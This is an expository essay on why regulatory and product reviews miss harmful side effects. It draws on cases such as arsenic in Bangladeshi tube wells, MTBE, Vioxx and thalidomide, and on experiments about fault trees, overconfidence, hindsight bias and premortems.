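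The retrospective studies contain a few effects that were probably unlisted, which researchers found while looking for something else. When California strawberry growers gave up the soil fumigant methyl bromide, new crop diseases appeared and may have slowed the switch to some of the alternatives. Fraas and colleagues describe the diseases as unanticipated. They came to light because an economist was trying to explain why the cost of the phase-out differed from the forecast.

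Washing machines are another likely case. Federal efficiency standards encouraged manufacturers to change their designs, and many front-loading machines then grew mould. A court-supervised settlement provided compensation for owners of front-loaders made between 2001 and 2010. Morgenstern cites the settlement when discussing a study that had used prices and quality ratings from *Consumer Reports* to judge the standards mostly a success. Those ratings rely heavily on laboratory tests, which are a poor way to find out how a machine performs after a year of home use.

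Nobody has worked through a random sample of rules looking for effects of this kind, so their frequency is unknown.

### Rules that lower one risk and raise another

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener looked directly for harmful side effects in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They called the danger that a rule is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger that increases as a result a "countervailing risk". They classified the trade-offs by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the original and whether it falls on the same people.

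| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

The sulfur dioxide program is an example of risk transfer. Plants could buy permits from one another, so the law limited the national total but not where the pollution was emitted. A study in Morgenstern's set found that permits moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the more densely populated East. In 2002, the one year studied, the damage to health was several billion dollars greater than if each plant had used only its own allotment of permits. Economists already knew that trading could concentrate pollution in the wrong places, so a reviewer could have listed this effect. Regulators also had established remedies available, such as dividing the country into trading zones.

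Risk transformation occurred when some pesticide rules led farmers to replace chemicals that linger in the environment with ones that break down faster but are more poisonous on contact. Wildlife and consumers may benefit, while farm workers face a greater risk of acute poisoning. In another well-known trade-off, the gasoline additive MTBE helped clean the air but polluted groundwater.

Graham and Wiener blamed such trade-offs partly on how governments divide their work. An agency responsible for clean air has little reason to study drinking water, and the people who will bear the new risk often have no voice in the decision. A reviewer from another agency could plausibly help.

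Like Merton's examples, their cases can't show how common the problem is. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that people who search only for countervailing harms will be biased against regulation, because rules also have side benefits. Harrington and colleagues mention several such benefits. For example, carmakers adopted computerized fuel injection to meet emission limits, and it also improved fuel economy. EPA credited its limit on lead in drinking water with reducing mineral deposits in pipes.

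### Changed behaviour that offsets a rule

A rule can also fail because people respond to it. The best-known example is the Peltzman effect, in which safer cars lead to riskier driving. Peltzman published his study in 1975, some years after the federal government began requiring new cars to have protective equipment such as seat belts and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. To cancel that benefit completely, riskier driving would have to make dangerous crashes about 20% more common.

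Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to project what the death rate would have been without the standards. The actual rate afterwards was about the same as his projection, so he concluded that the standards had saved no lives overall. In the national figures, fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars and more pedestrians seemed to be getting killed, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. His comparison between states did not show this pattern. The method also depends heavily on the projection. If something else made the roads more dangerous after 1965, he would have attributed the extra deaths to drivers' response to the standards.

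The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a more direct test in 2003. American states had begun requiring people to wear seat belts at different times, and belt use rose when they did. People who choose to wear belts may already be more careful drivers, so Cohen and Einav relied on the changes in use that the laws caused. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths should have risen among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, but the researchers found no significant increase. Wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

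Their result doesn't strictly refute Peltzman, who studied a whole package of devices in an earlier period. But it is better evidence on seat belts, because it comes from comparing places that changed their laws at different times rather than from one national projection. A reviewer in 1966 could quickly have listed "drivers may take more risks" as a possible effect, but economists were still arguing about its size almost forty years later.

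Agencies may overlook changes in firms' behaviour because of how they calculate costs. Fraas and colleagues note that EPA typically estimates the cost of equipment and assumes that the firm will otherwise carry on as before. EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new emission standard. The railways rebuilt only 6% of them, perhaps because they preferred to delay the expense and pay more to run the old ones. Some paper mills responded to limits on pollution from bleaching by making less bleached paper.

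People may respond before a rule applies to them. Under the Endangered Species Act, officials can designate land as critical habitat, which may restrict what the owner does with it. One of the studies Morgenstern summarizes found some signs that owners had developed such land faster before the designation, possibly to avoid a conflict later. An auditor who starts measuring on the day of the designation would miss this earlier loss of habitat.

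## Case histories of effects that passed review

Audits count wrong forecasts, but they seldom show how a particular effect got past reviewers. Learning that requires evidence from individual cases, such as trial results, court judgments, company e-mails or a reviewer's own recollections. In four well-documented cases, a serious harm passed review, and in a fifth, reviewers stopped one.

An effect can pass review because it isn't on anyone's checklist, so nobody tests for it. Reviewers can also note an effect but decide it hardly matters, or see it in the data and accept a harmless explanation.

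Like Merton's examples, these cases attracted attention because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often such effects pass review. They probably also exaggerate how often somebody knew of the problem in advance. Three of the four failures led to lawsuits, which bring out memos by people who knew something. When nobody knew anything, there is less to find and less reason to sue. Hindsight bias also makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

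### Arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh

Rural families in Bangladesh used to drink from ponds and other surface water, which carried microbes that killed many small children. In the 1970s UNICEF and the Department of Public Health Engineering began installing tube wells, which were pipes 5 centimetres wide and usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. Private owners later added millions more. Deaths before the age of five fell from 247 per thousand in 1960 to 112 in 1996, and Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, in *Toxic torts*, attribute at least part of the fall to the clean water.

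The water was low in bacteria, but much of it contained arsenic, which occurs naturally in the delta's sediments and has no colour, taste or smell. In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 samples in 41 districts and found that 35% exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, by Smith, Lingas and Rahman, reports the Survey's estimate that about 21 million people were exposed to arsenic above that limit. Skin lesions typically appear after about ten years, and cancers after more than twenty.

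Standard water tests did not include arsenic when the wells went in because, according to Smith and colleagues, nobody recognized it as a problem in water supplies. That may be true of Bangladesh, but it is too generous as a claim about the rest of the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) had published limits for arsenic in drinking water since 1958, and by the late 1960s doctors in Taiwan had linked arsenic in wells to skin cancer. UNICEF's usual defence, which Atkins and colleagues quote, is the narrower claim that nobody had ever found arsenic in the kind of geological formations that Bangladesh has. Toxicologists knew that arsenic was dangerous, but the engineers had no particular reason to suspect these sediments.

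That defence became weaker in the 1980s. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified arsenic lesions in patients from the Indian state of West Bengal, who got their water mainly from tube wells. By 1987 several patients had come from neighbouring Bangladesh. *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* reports that nobody anticipated the same problem in Bangladesh until 1993, although the two areas share a border and similar landforms. That year WHO raised the possibility, and government engineers found arsenic in four wells in one village. The warning had been available for ten years, but it came from a skin clinic in another country, and people who drill wells have little reason to follow dermatology.

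In 1992, the British Geological Survey tested well water in Bangladesh for 31 trace elements as part of an irrigation project, but it missed the arsenic because it did not test for it. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful lumps on his hands and feet, later sued the Survey's parent body for negligence. He argued that a reasonably competent hydrogeologist should have known in 1992 that arsenic might be present. The parent body replied that no reasonably experienced researcher would have tested for it there without a special reason.

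The House of Lords dismissed the claim in 2006 without a trial, so no court decided who was right. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the Lords held that the Survey had no duty to test the water for anything. In a passage quoted in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, they added that even if there had been a duty, it would have been hard to show that the Survey was negligent in not questioning "the current orthodoxy" that arsenic tests were unnecessary.

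Lawyers also disagreed about what a reader should have understood from the Survey's report. The Lords pointed out that it named the elements tested and did not mention arsenic, so nobody could suppose that the Survey had looked for it. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a legal commentary on an earlier ruling in the case, says that the Bangladeshi authorities reasonably took the report to mean the water was safe. Both views are understandable. A list of 31 elements looks thorough, and to notice that arsenic was missing, a reader needed a second list to compare it with, such as WHO's drinking-water guidelines. The comparison would have taken a few minutes.

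If UNICEF had foreseen the arsenic, it would probably still have been right to install the wells, because the ponds were killing children. But it could have tested the wells. A campaign that began in 2001 tested wells with field kits, and 1.4 million had been painted red as unsafe and 3.5 million green by 2005, according to *Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells*.

### MTBE and the groundwater

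Hardly anyone involved with the Bangladeshi wells suspected arsenic. Many people did know about the danger that the gasoline additive MTBE posed to groundwater, but the officials who first allowed it in American fuel were not required to consider that danger.

MTBE raises the octane of gasoline, and its oxygen helps the fuel burn more cleanly. Refiners began using it in the late 1970s as they phased out lead. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could permit a new additive that would not make cars' emission controls fail. In 1979 the EPA permitted gasoline with up to 7% MTBE on that basis.

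Filling stations store gasoline in underground tanks, which can leak. Many gasoline ingredients cling to the soil or break down fairly near the leak. MTBE, another ingredient, travels further because it dissolves easily in water, clings to very little and breaks down slowly. Even small amounts make drinking water taste and smell unpleasant.

EWG's *MTBE With Knowledge* cites internal oil company documents to report that company studies from 1980 or earlier showed MTBE contaminating groundwater virtually everywhere it was used. EWG is a campaign group, and it published this while oil companies were asking Congress to protect them from liability, so it had a reason to choose the most damaging documents. But a California jury that saw company documents found against Shell, Texaco and other firms. Some of the evidence was already public. By 1986 scientists in Maine had publicly reported MTBE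 in well water and recommended either keeping it out of gasoline or storing the mixture in tanks with a second barrier against leaks.

By then the industry was adding 54,000 barrels of MTBE a day to gasoline, and by 1991 it was using more than 100,000. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require oxygen-containing additives in gasoline in the most polluted areas. The Act let manufacturers choose the additive, according to *Expert panel to review use of MTBE and other oxygenates in gasoline*, a report from the environmental news service edie. Most refiners chose MTBE. Because Congress had approved only a type of additive, no one had to decide whether MTBE was acceptable given its effect on groundwater.

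After MTBE turned up in drinking water in Maine, California and elsewhere, EPA convened a panel of air and water experts, environmentalists, and representatives of the oil, ethanol and MTBE industries. In 1999 the panel reported detectable MTBE in 5–10% of drinking water supplies in the areas that used the most oxygenated fuel, according to edie's *MTBE reductions imminent as EPA panel confirms the chemical improves air*. Detectable amounts are not necessarily dangerous, but in many places customers noticed the taste or smell, and suppliers had to treat the water or stop using the source. The panel also confirmed that the fuel had made the air cleaner. It recommended using less MTBE and removing the rule that reformulated gasoline must contain 2% oxygen.

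In 1979, the checklist did not include groundwater. By 1990 people had noted the danger, but it is less clear whether those who shaped the law discounted it or never heard of it. Anyone who wanted to discount it could point out that the government was already making station owners upgrade their tanks. But about 20% of the storage systems had still not been upgraded when the panel reported, according to EPA, and some of the upgraded ones also leaked. The impact statements for American metal mines had similarly relied on liners and embankments.

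Reading the 1979 application more carefully probably would not have helped, because the question was about emission controls. A reader who worked on drinking water would have had a much better chance of foreseeing the problem. That person needed to know only that tanks leak and that MTBE dissolves easily in water, and both facts were available without new research.

### The thistle weevil

The people who approved the release of the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in North America already had evidence that it could attack native plants. Officials began releasing it in 1968 to control weeds of the genus *Carduus*, including musk thistle, a European plant that had spread through the continent's pastures. The weevil, also European, lays its eggs on thistle flower heads, and its larvae eat the developing seeds. North America's native thistles belong to a related genus, *Cirsium*.

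Before such a release, entomologists offer the insect various plants and record where the adults feed and lay eggs, and whether the larvae survive. The European tests showed that this weevil could live on *Cirsium* as well as *Carduus*, though it preferred *Carduus*. Because of that preference, the reviewers seem to have expected little damage to native thistles. They also gave such damage little weight, since few people in the 1960s valued wild thistles. They worried more about related crops, such as artichokes and safflower.

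The weevil has since fed on at least 25 native species, according to *Host Utilization of Field-Caged Native and Introduced Thistle Species by Rhinocyllus conicus* (Wiggins, Grant and colleagues, 2010). On the Nebraska prairie, it reduced seed production in one of them, Platte thistle, which became scarcer.

When ecologists tested weevils that had been living on the native Platte thistle, the insects still preferred musk thistle. This suggests the weevil had not evolved a taste for native thistles after it arrived, which would have largely excused the original testers. Their tests had measured the preference correctly, and the mistake was to conclude from it that the damage would be small. A weevil will choose musk thistle when both plants are available, but on a prairie with little musk thistle it may find only native ones.

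The damage also depends on the number of weevils. Suppose they lay only 5% of their eggs on native thistles, but abundant musk thistle lets their population grow a hundredfold. The native plants then receive five times as many eggs as the original population laid on all plants together. A successful release is therefore more dangerous to the native plants than a failed one. Dodge (2005), in *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus planus and Rhinocyllus conicus*, notes that entomologists want a control agent that reproduces quickly and spreads widely, which are also the traits of an invasive pest.

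The harm could take decades to appear. Louda (1998), in *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*, reported that no weevils emerged from two native thistles, including Platte thistle, at two Nebraska preserves from 1977 to 1993, and that their numbers grew only after that. An auditor visiting those preserves twenty years after the first release would have concluded that the reviewers were right.

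The test results already included the fact a reader needed to catch the problem. But a more careful reader with the same priorities would probably have reached the same decision. A prairie ecologist might have objected, because they would have cared about the native thistles and asked how many weevils there would eventually be.

American review now includes a broader range of members, but it can also err by rejecting insects that would do no harm. A committee with members from federal agencies, other organizations, Canada and Mexico advises the US Department of Agriculture on insects proposed for weed control. *Successes We May Not Have Had* describes a weevil that the committee recommended for use against yellow starthistle but the department refused because of harm it might do. An insect can often live on more plants in a cage than it uses in the wild, so a department that relies on cage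 tests will keep out some harmless insects. For *Rhinocyllus conicus*, though, the cage tests were a fair indication of the risk.

### Rofecoxib and the naproxen explanation

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, for arthritis in 1999. The trials behind the approval lasted only three to six months and involved low-risk patients, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, one involved in pain and one that protects the stomach lining, so they can cause stomach bleeding. Rofecoxib was designed to block only the enzyme involved in pain.

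Merck ran VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to test whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had half as many of these problems but five times the rate of heart attacks (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20).

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the figures alone could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together. But naproxen's benefit would have had to be remarkably large. If rofecoxib had no effect, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, or two out of five at the low end of the confidence interval.

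Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer group's newsletter, reported that an FDA medical officer made a similar comparison for cardiovascular events in general. Naproxen would have had to reduce these events by 58%, whereas aspirin had reduced them by 25–30% in placebo-controlled trials. Aspirin's effect on platelets is also irreversible, while naproxen's soon wears off. The officer added that no study supported the assumption that naproxen protected the heart, and that the earlier rofecoxib trials might have shown no problem because most were short and used low doses. The newsletter's view was that both explanations were partly true.

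A careful reader of the file had therefore seen the weakness in Merck's explanation. FDA's outside advisers met in February 2001 to discuss the trial. Merck told them in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) that the results supported a label distinguishing rofecoxib from older painkillers. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes Merck's aggressive marketing of the drug during the same period. In September 2001, FDA sent Merck a warning letter objecting to how the company described VIGOR. The label did not include the trial's results until April 2002, after what the trade publication Pink Sheet called an extensive period of negotiations.

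The naproxen explanation failed because of a trial with a different purpose. Merck was testing rofecoxib against a placebo in 2,600 patients with colon polyps, and the trial excluded people with cardiovascular disease. Heart attacks or strokes occurred in 3.5% of the patients on rofecoxib and 1.9% of those on the placebo, or about one extra case for every 60 patients. Naproxen could not account for this difference because the comparison was with a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004. The cardiologist Topol (2004) wrote in *Failing the Public Health* that the risk had come to light "only by happenstance".

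As with alosetron and grepafloxacin, one failure can't show how sceptical reviewers should be in general. A reviewer in 2001 could see that Merck's explanation was strained, but only another trial could settle whether it was right. Meanwhile, the drug stayed on sale.

### Why the United States refused thalidomide

Delay kept thalidomide off the U.S. market. In September 1960, FDA gave Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, an application from the American company Merrell to sell the drug as a sedative. It was already popular in Europe. Kelsey recalled in an interview published by FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start for a new reviewer.

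The FDA then had 60 days to object to a new drug. If it did nothing, even if only because someone forgot the deadline, the company could start selling. But the agency could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete and explaining what was missing.

The chemist on the review team could read German and noticed errors in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be why large doses had not hurt them. Kelsey, the medical reviewer, thought the claims were too glowing for the evidence, which included about 30 doctors' reports, many of them more like testimonials than studies. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, dismissed one section as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The historian Warsh (2018) objects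 to the popular story of one woman standing alone against a drug company, because Kelsey belonged to a team that was applying new professional standards.

Kelsey's first objections were not about birth defects. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she thought Merrell had not proved the drug safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. She asked for better evidence, then rejected the second set of studies as well.

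Early in 1961, Kelsey found a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after long use of thalidomide. European companies already knew about this nerve damage, and Kelsey believed their labels had carried a warning when Merrell applied. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but did not mention it until she asked. He then went to Europe and, when he returned, said the damage was not especially serious and might be due to poor diet.

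Like Merck's account of naproxen, this was a harmless explanation for a worrying result. But Murray had to convince the reviewers before Merrell could sell the drug, and he failed. On November 30, 1961, he telephoned Kelsey to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because it caused birth malformations. He hoped the connection was a coincidence, and Merrell did not immediately withdraw its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* The refusal did not protect everyone in the United States, because Merrell had already distributed pills to doctors for what it called clinical trials, and some of their patients were pregnant.

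Kelsey could not have learned from the original application that thalidomide caused birth defects, however carefully she read it. The reviewers stopped the drug because they could refuse it for lack of evidence without identifying the harm. This power can protect people from effects nobody has thought of, though it also delays good drugs whose makers submit poor studies.

It also depended on Merrell's application being poor. Kelsey suspected that the company had put too little effort into it because success in Europe made approval look certain. If Merrell had hired better investigators and run good trials in adults who were not pregnant, it might have answered her first objections and had thalidomide on sale months before anyone in America heard about the birth defects.

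## Experiments on foresight and on checking lists of risks

To find the gap in the British Geological Survey's report, a reader had to notice that a list of 31 elements didn't include arsenic. Case histories can't show how often people notice such omissions. In an experiment, however, the researcher removes something on purpose and so knows what the reader should have noticed.

### A diagram with branches removed

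Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to judge a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree is an engineering diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into main branches, with specific causes listed under each. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a final category for all other problems.

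*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the numbers. A group of 93 students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 failures to start each category caused. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, did the same with trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The researchers told all three groups that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

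Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". In the full tree, for example, students attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. When those three branches were removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

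| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The size of that advantage is very uncertain, because only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 saw the full one. But the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing. They knew that ignition systems fail, because those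 who saw the full tree blamed the ignition for a quarter of all failures.

In a second study, the researchers found the same pattern and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who had seen a shortened tree thought a failure less likely. This suggests that leaving risks off a list can make the whole plan look safer to the person approving it.

The researchers compared the groups with each other and not with repair records, so the experiment shows that people's judgments were inconsistent but not whose were accurate. Some participants may also have interpreted the remaining labels broadly. A student who thought of a faulty spark plug and saw no ignition branch might reasonably have counted it under "other engine problems".

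Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, called this explanation ambiguity and tested it against two others. One was availability, meaning that the missing causes don't come to mind. The other was credibility, meaning that people assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important. To separate these explanations, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately examined which causes people could come up with.

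A reviewer may overlook a risk missing from a plan because it doesn't come to mind, or because they assume a competent planner must have ruled it out. These causes would need different remedies. If the risk doesn't come to mind, the reviewer could write a list of risks before opening the plan and then compare the two. That would help less if the reviewer can think of the risk but trusts the planner to have dealt with it. Such trust is often sensible, since nobody can recheck everything, but it may make a reviewer more likely to miss an omission by a planner with a good record than by one with a bad record.

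A finished plan resembles the shortened tree because someone else has already chosen the headings. Readers can judge from the plan itself whether each listed risk is about the right size, but they can find an unlisted risk only by remembering it or learning of it from a colleague or another document. Environmental auditors who start from the listed predictions have the same difficulty. The students had an advantage over most reviewers because they were asked directly how much the diagram had left out.

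A list can also include every component but omit an event that disables several at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the core. The designers meant these systems to be independent, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

### How much room experts leave for error

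Experts can also be too sure about the effects they do consider. In one test that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8%. But their errors probably weren't independent. All seven were judging the same embankment, so a shared assumption could have misled them all, just as several reviewers can overlook the same effect.

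Many other groups have shown the same overconfidence. In experiments, people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of including the right figure, but the figure fell outside the range 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. In another study, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration reduced their overconfidence somewhat but did not eliminate it.

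These mistakes lead people to misjudge effects. A reviewer can allow for this by asking what would happen if the true figure were well outside the expert's range.

### Running a simulated region

Reading a list of risks is easier in one way than real planning, because the items on the list don't change. In *The Logic of Failure* (1989), the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner described his studies of what people do when the effects of their decisions interact and are delayed.

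One of his computer simulations modeled Tanaland, an imaginary region in East Africa. Twelve participants each had complete power over it for ten simulated years and could step in at six points. Most began by improving the food supply and medical care. Fewer people died, the population grew faster and faster, and eventually food production couldn't keep up and there was a famine. In another simulation, participants helped cattle herders in a dry region by drilling wells and fighting the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle. The herds grew until they destroyed the pasture.

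The Tanaland result casts some doubt on Hirschman's suggestion that governments notice perverse effects because they make policy in repeated small steps. Dörner's participants could also correct their course, but for several years everything they were watching improved, so they saw little to correct.

In a larger study, 48 people each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated German town with a watch factory that belonged to the municipality. They also governed for ten simulated years. Some left the town better off and others ruined it. Dörner and his colleagues compared the two kinds of mayor and found several differences in how they worked:

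- The successful mayors made more decisions, and when they pursued a goal they acted on more parts of the town at once.
- They asked why things happened as well as what was happening, and they treated their first explanation as a guess to check. The unsuccessful ones tended to take it as true.
- They stayed with a problem for longer. The others jumped from one subject to the next when they ran into difficulty, or buried themselves in something minor that they could manage.

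These differences are plausible, but the researchers only observed them and did not assign people to work one way or the other. A mayor whose town is thriving has more time to ask why things happen, so some of the good habits may have resulted from success. The early finding that intelligence tests hardly predicted who would do well has not held up in general. Stadler and colleagues combined later studies of such simulations in *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (2015) and found a moderate correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance.

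These results may also apply less well to unlisted effects, because a programmer had thought of every side effect in Tanaland. A participant could in principle have worked each one out by asking the right questions, whereas the arsenic in Bangladesh was harder to foresee. The simulations do show that people overlook even findable effects when those effects are delayed. But each participant was in charge throughout the simulation, while a reviewer usually approves a plan once and never sees it run.

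### Blaming reviewers afterward

When a plan goes wrong, people ask whether the reviewers should have seen it coming, but by then they know the outcome, which the reviewers didn't. In the standard experiment on this, from 1975, Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted 2003). Some students read only the account. The others also read a final sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one, though for most of these students it was false.

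One account concerned a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won thought the chance had been 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who didn't know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

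The ending students read also changed which facts they thought mattered. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact more important than students who hadn't read an ending did, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it slightly less important. Similarly, a warning memo that was one of many documents when an official received it can look, after an accident, like the one that should have determined the decision.

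A fair investigator would try to set the outcome aside. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to try this, answering as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the effect hardly shrank, averaging 9.2 points. He then asked 94 more to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the effect still averaged 8.7 points. Courts and inquiries do something close to this last task when they ask what a reasonable reviewer would have foreseen.

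People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A reviewer who says years later "I always had doubts about that drug" may be sincere but wrong, so a dated note from the time is much better evidence.

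Fischhoff acknowledged that it can be reasonable to change one's mind after learning an outcome. If a drug proves toxic, that is some evidence that the earlier signs of toxicity were real. But it is a mistake to suppose that reviewers could have used that evidence before the outcome was known.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a database of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. In one of them, reported in the preprint *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference in their main comparison and only a small effect, of 0.12 standard deviations, when they pooled all the comparisons. Both failed attempts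 also looked at symptoms of depression and may come from the same project, in which case they shouldn't count as two independent failures. The effect is famous, but these mixed results make its size in short vignettes less certain.

The effect was larger in a test that more closely resembled how people are blamed in practice. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood that would damage riverside property. One group considered this before any flood, as if at an administrative hearing, while others considered parallel evidence as if at a trial after the flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the first group thought the city should hire extra staff for the winter, compared with 56.9% of those who knew about the flood.

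If the groups were otherwise alike, about 33 of every 57 people who would blame the city afterward would have made the same choice as the city beforehand. Part of the difference may come from the setting, because people at a trial have an injured owner in front of them. But real reviewers who have made a mistake also face someone who was harmed.

Hindsight can also distort an audit. An auditor who knows that mercury later built up in the fish may read a vague entry for "effects on fish" as a warning that the reviewers ignored, and so count an unlisted effect as a misjudged one. One way to check is to give the original file to experts who don't know the outcomes, mixed in with files on projects that turned out well, and ask which projects they would refuse. This would be hard for a case as famous as rofecoxib, but most failures are much more obscure.

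Hindsight can make reviewers less careful, as well as make their critics unfair. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, warns that people who find few surprises in the past because they underestimate how much they have to learn may be surprised often in the future. An agency that thinks its last failure was easy to foresee may decide it only needs more attentive staff, when it needs a specialist or a longer trial.

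### Imagining that the plan has failed

Some people have tried to make practical use of the effect of knowing an outcome. In a premortem, the members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed badly, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method with *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. One attraction of the method is that someone who was afraid to seem disloyal by criticizing the plan can now look clever by explaining its failure.

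Klein cited an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, *Back to the Future* (1989), and wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The experiment supports a weaker claim. The researchers asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct.

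The number of reasons a team lists doesn't show how useful a premortem was. Suppose a team reviewing a dam normally lists 10 reasons it might fail, 2 of which are real dangers, and a premortem raises the total by 30%, to 13. If the three extra reasons are all imaginary, the team is no better protected and has to spend time on three false alarms. If one of them is the landslide that would have destroyed the valley, the premortem was very valuable.

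Fischhoff's data give some reason for doubt. In his third experiment, students who had been told an outcome gave more reasons for their judgments than students who hadn't, even though three of the four outcomes in each set had never happened. People can evidently explain an outcome, such as a Gurkha victory, quite well whether or not it happened.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as a general critique or a list of pros and cons. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. This is useful if they had been too confident, as people often are. But a reviewer has to tell good plans from bad ones, and a method that lowered confidence in every plan equally wouldn't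 help with that.

A better test would use old plans whose failures the researchers know but the participants don't. One group would do a premortem and another an ordinary critique of the same length, and the researchers would count the real failures each group named and the false alarms it raised. Premortems take little effort, so a reviewer may reasonably use one without waiting for this evidence, but it would be a mistake to approve a plan because the premortem turned up nothing serious.

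### Forecasting the results of trials

Most of the people in these experiments were students with unfamiliar material and little at stake. Fischhoff's first questionnaires took them 20 to 30 minutes. Professional reviewers may have months, and they can consult specialists or send an application back, as Kelsey did. They also face pressures the students didn't, such as deadlines and sponsors who want an answer. The results for mechanics and engineers show that experience doesn't remove the errors, but nobody can apply the 41% from the car diagram to a dam. The experiments are better evidence of which mistakes people tend to make than of how often an agency makes them.

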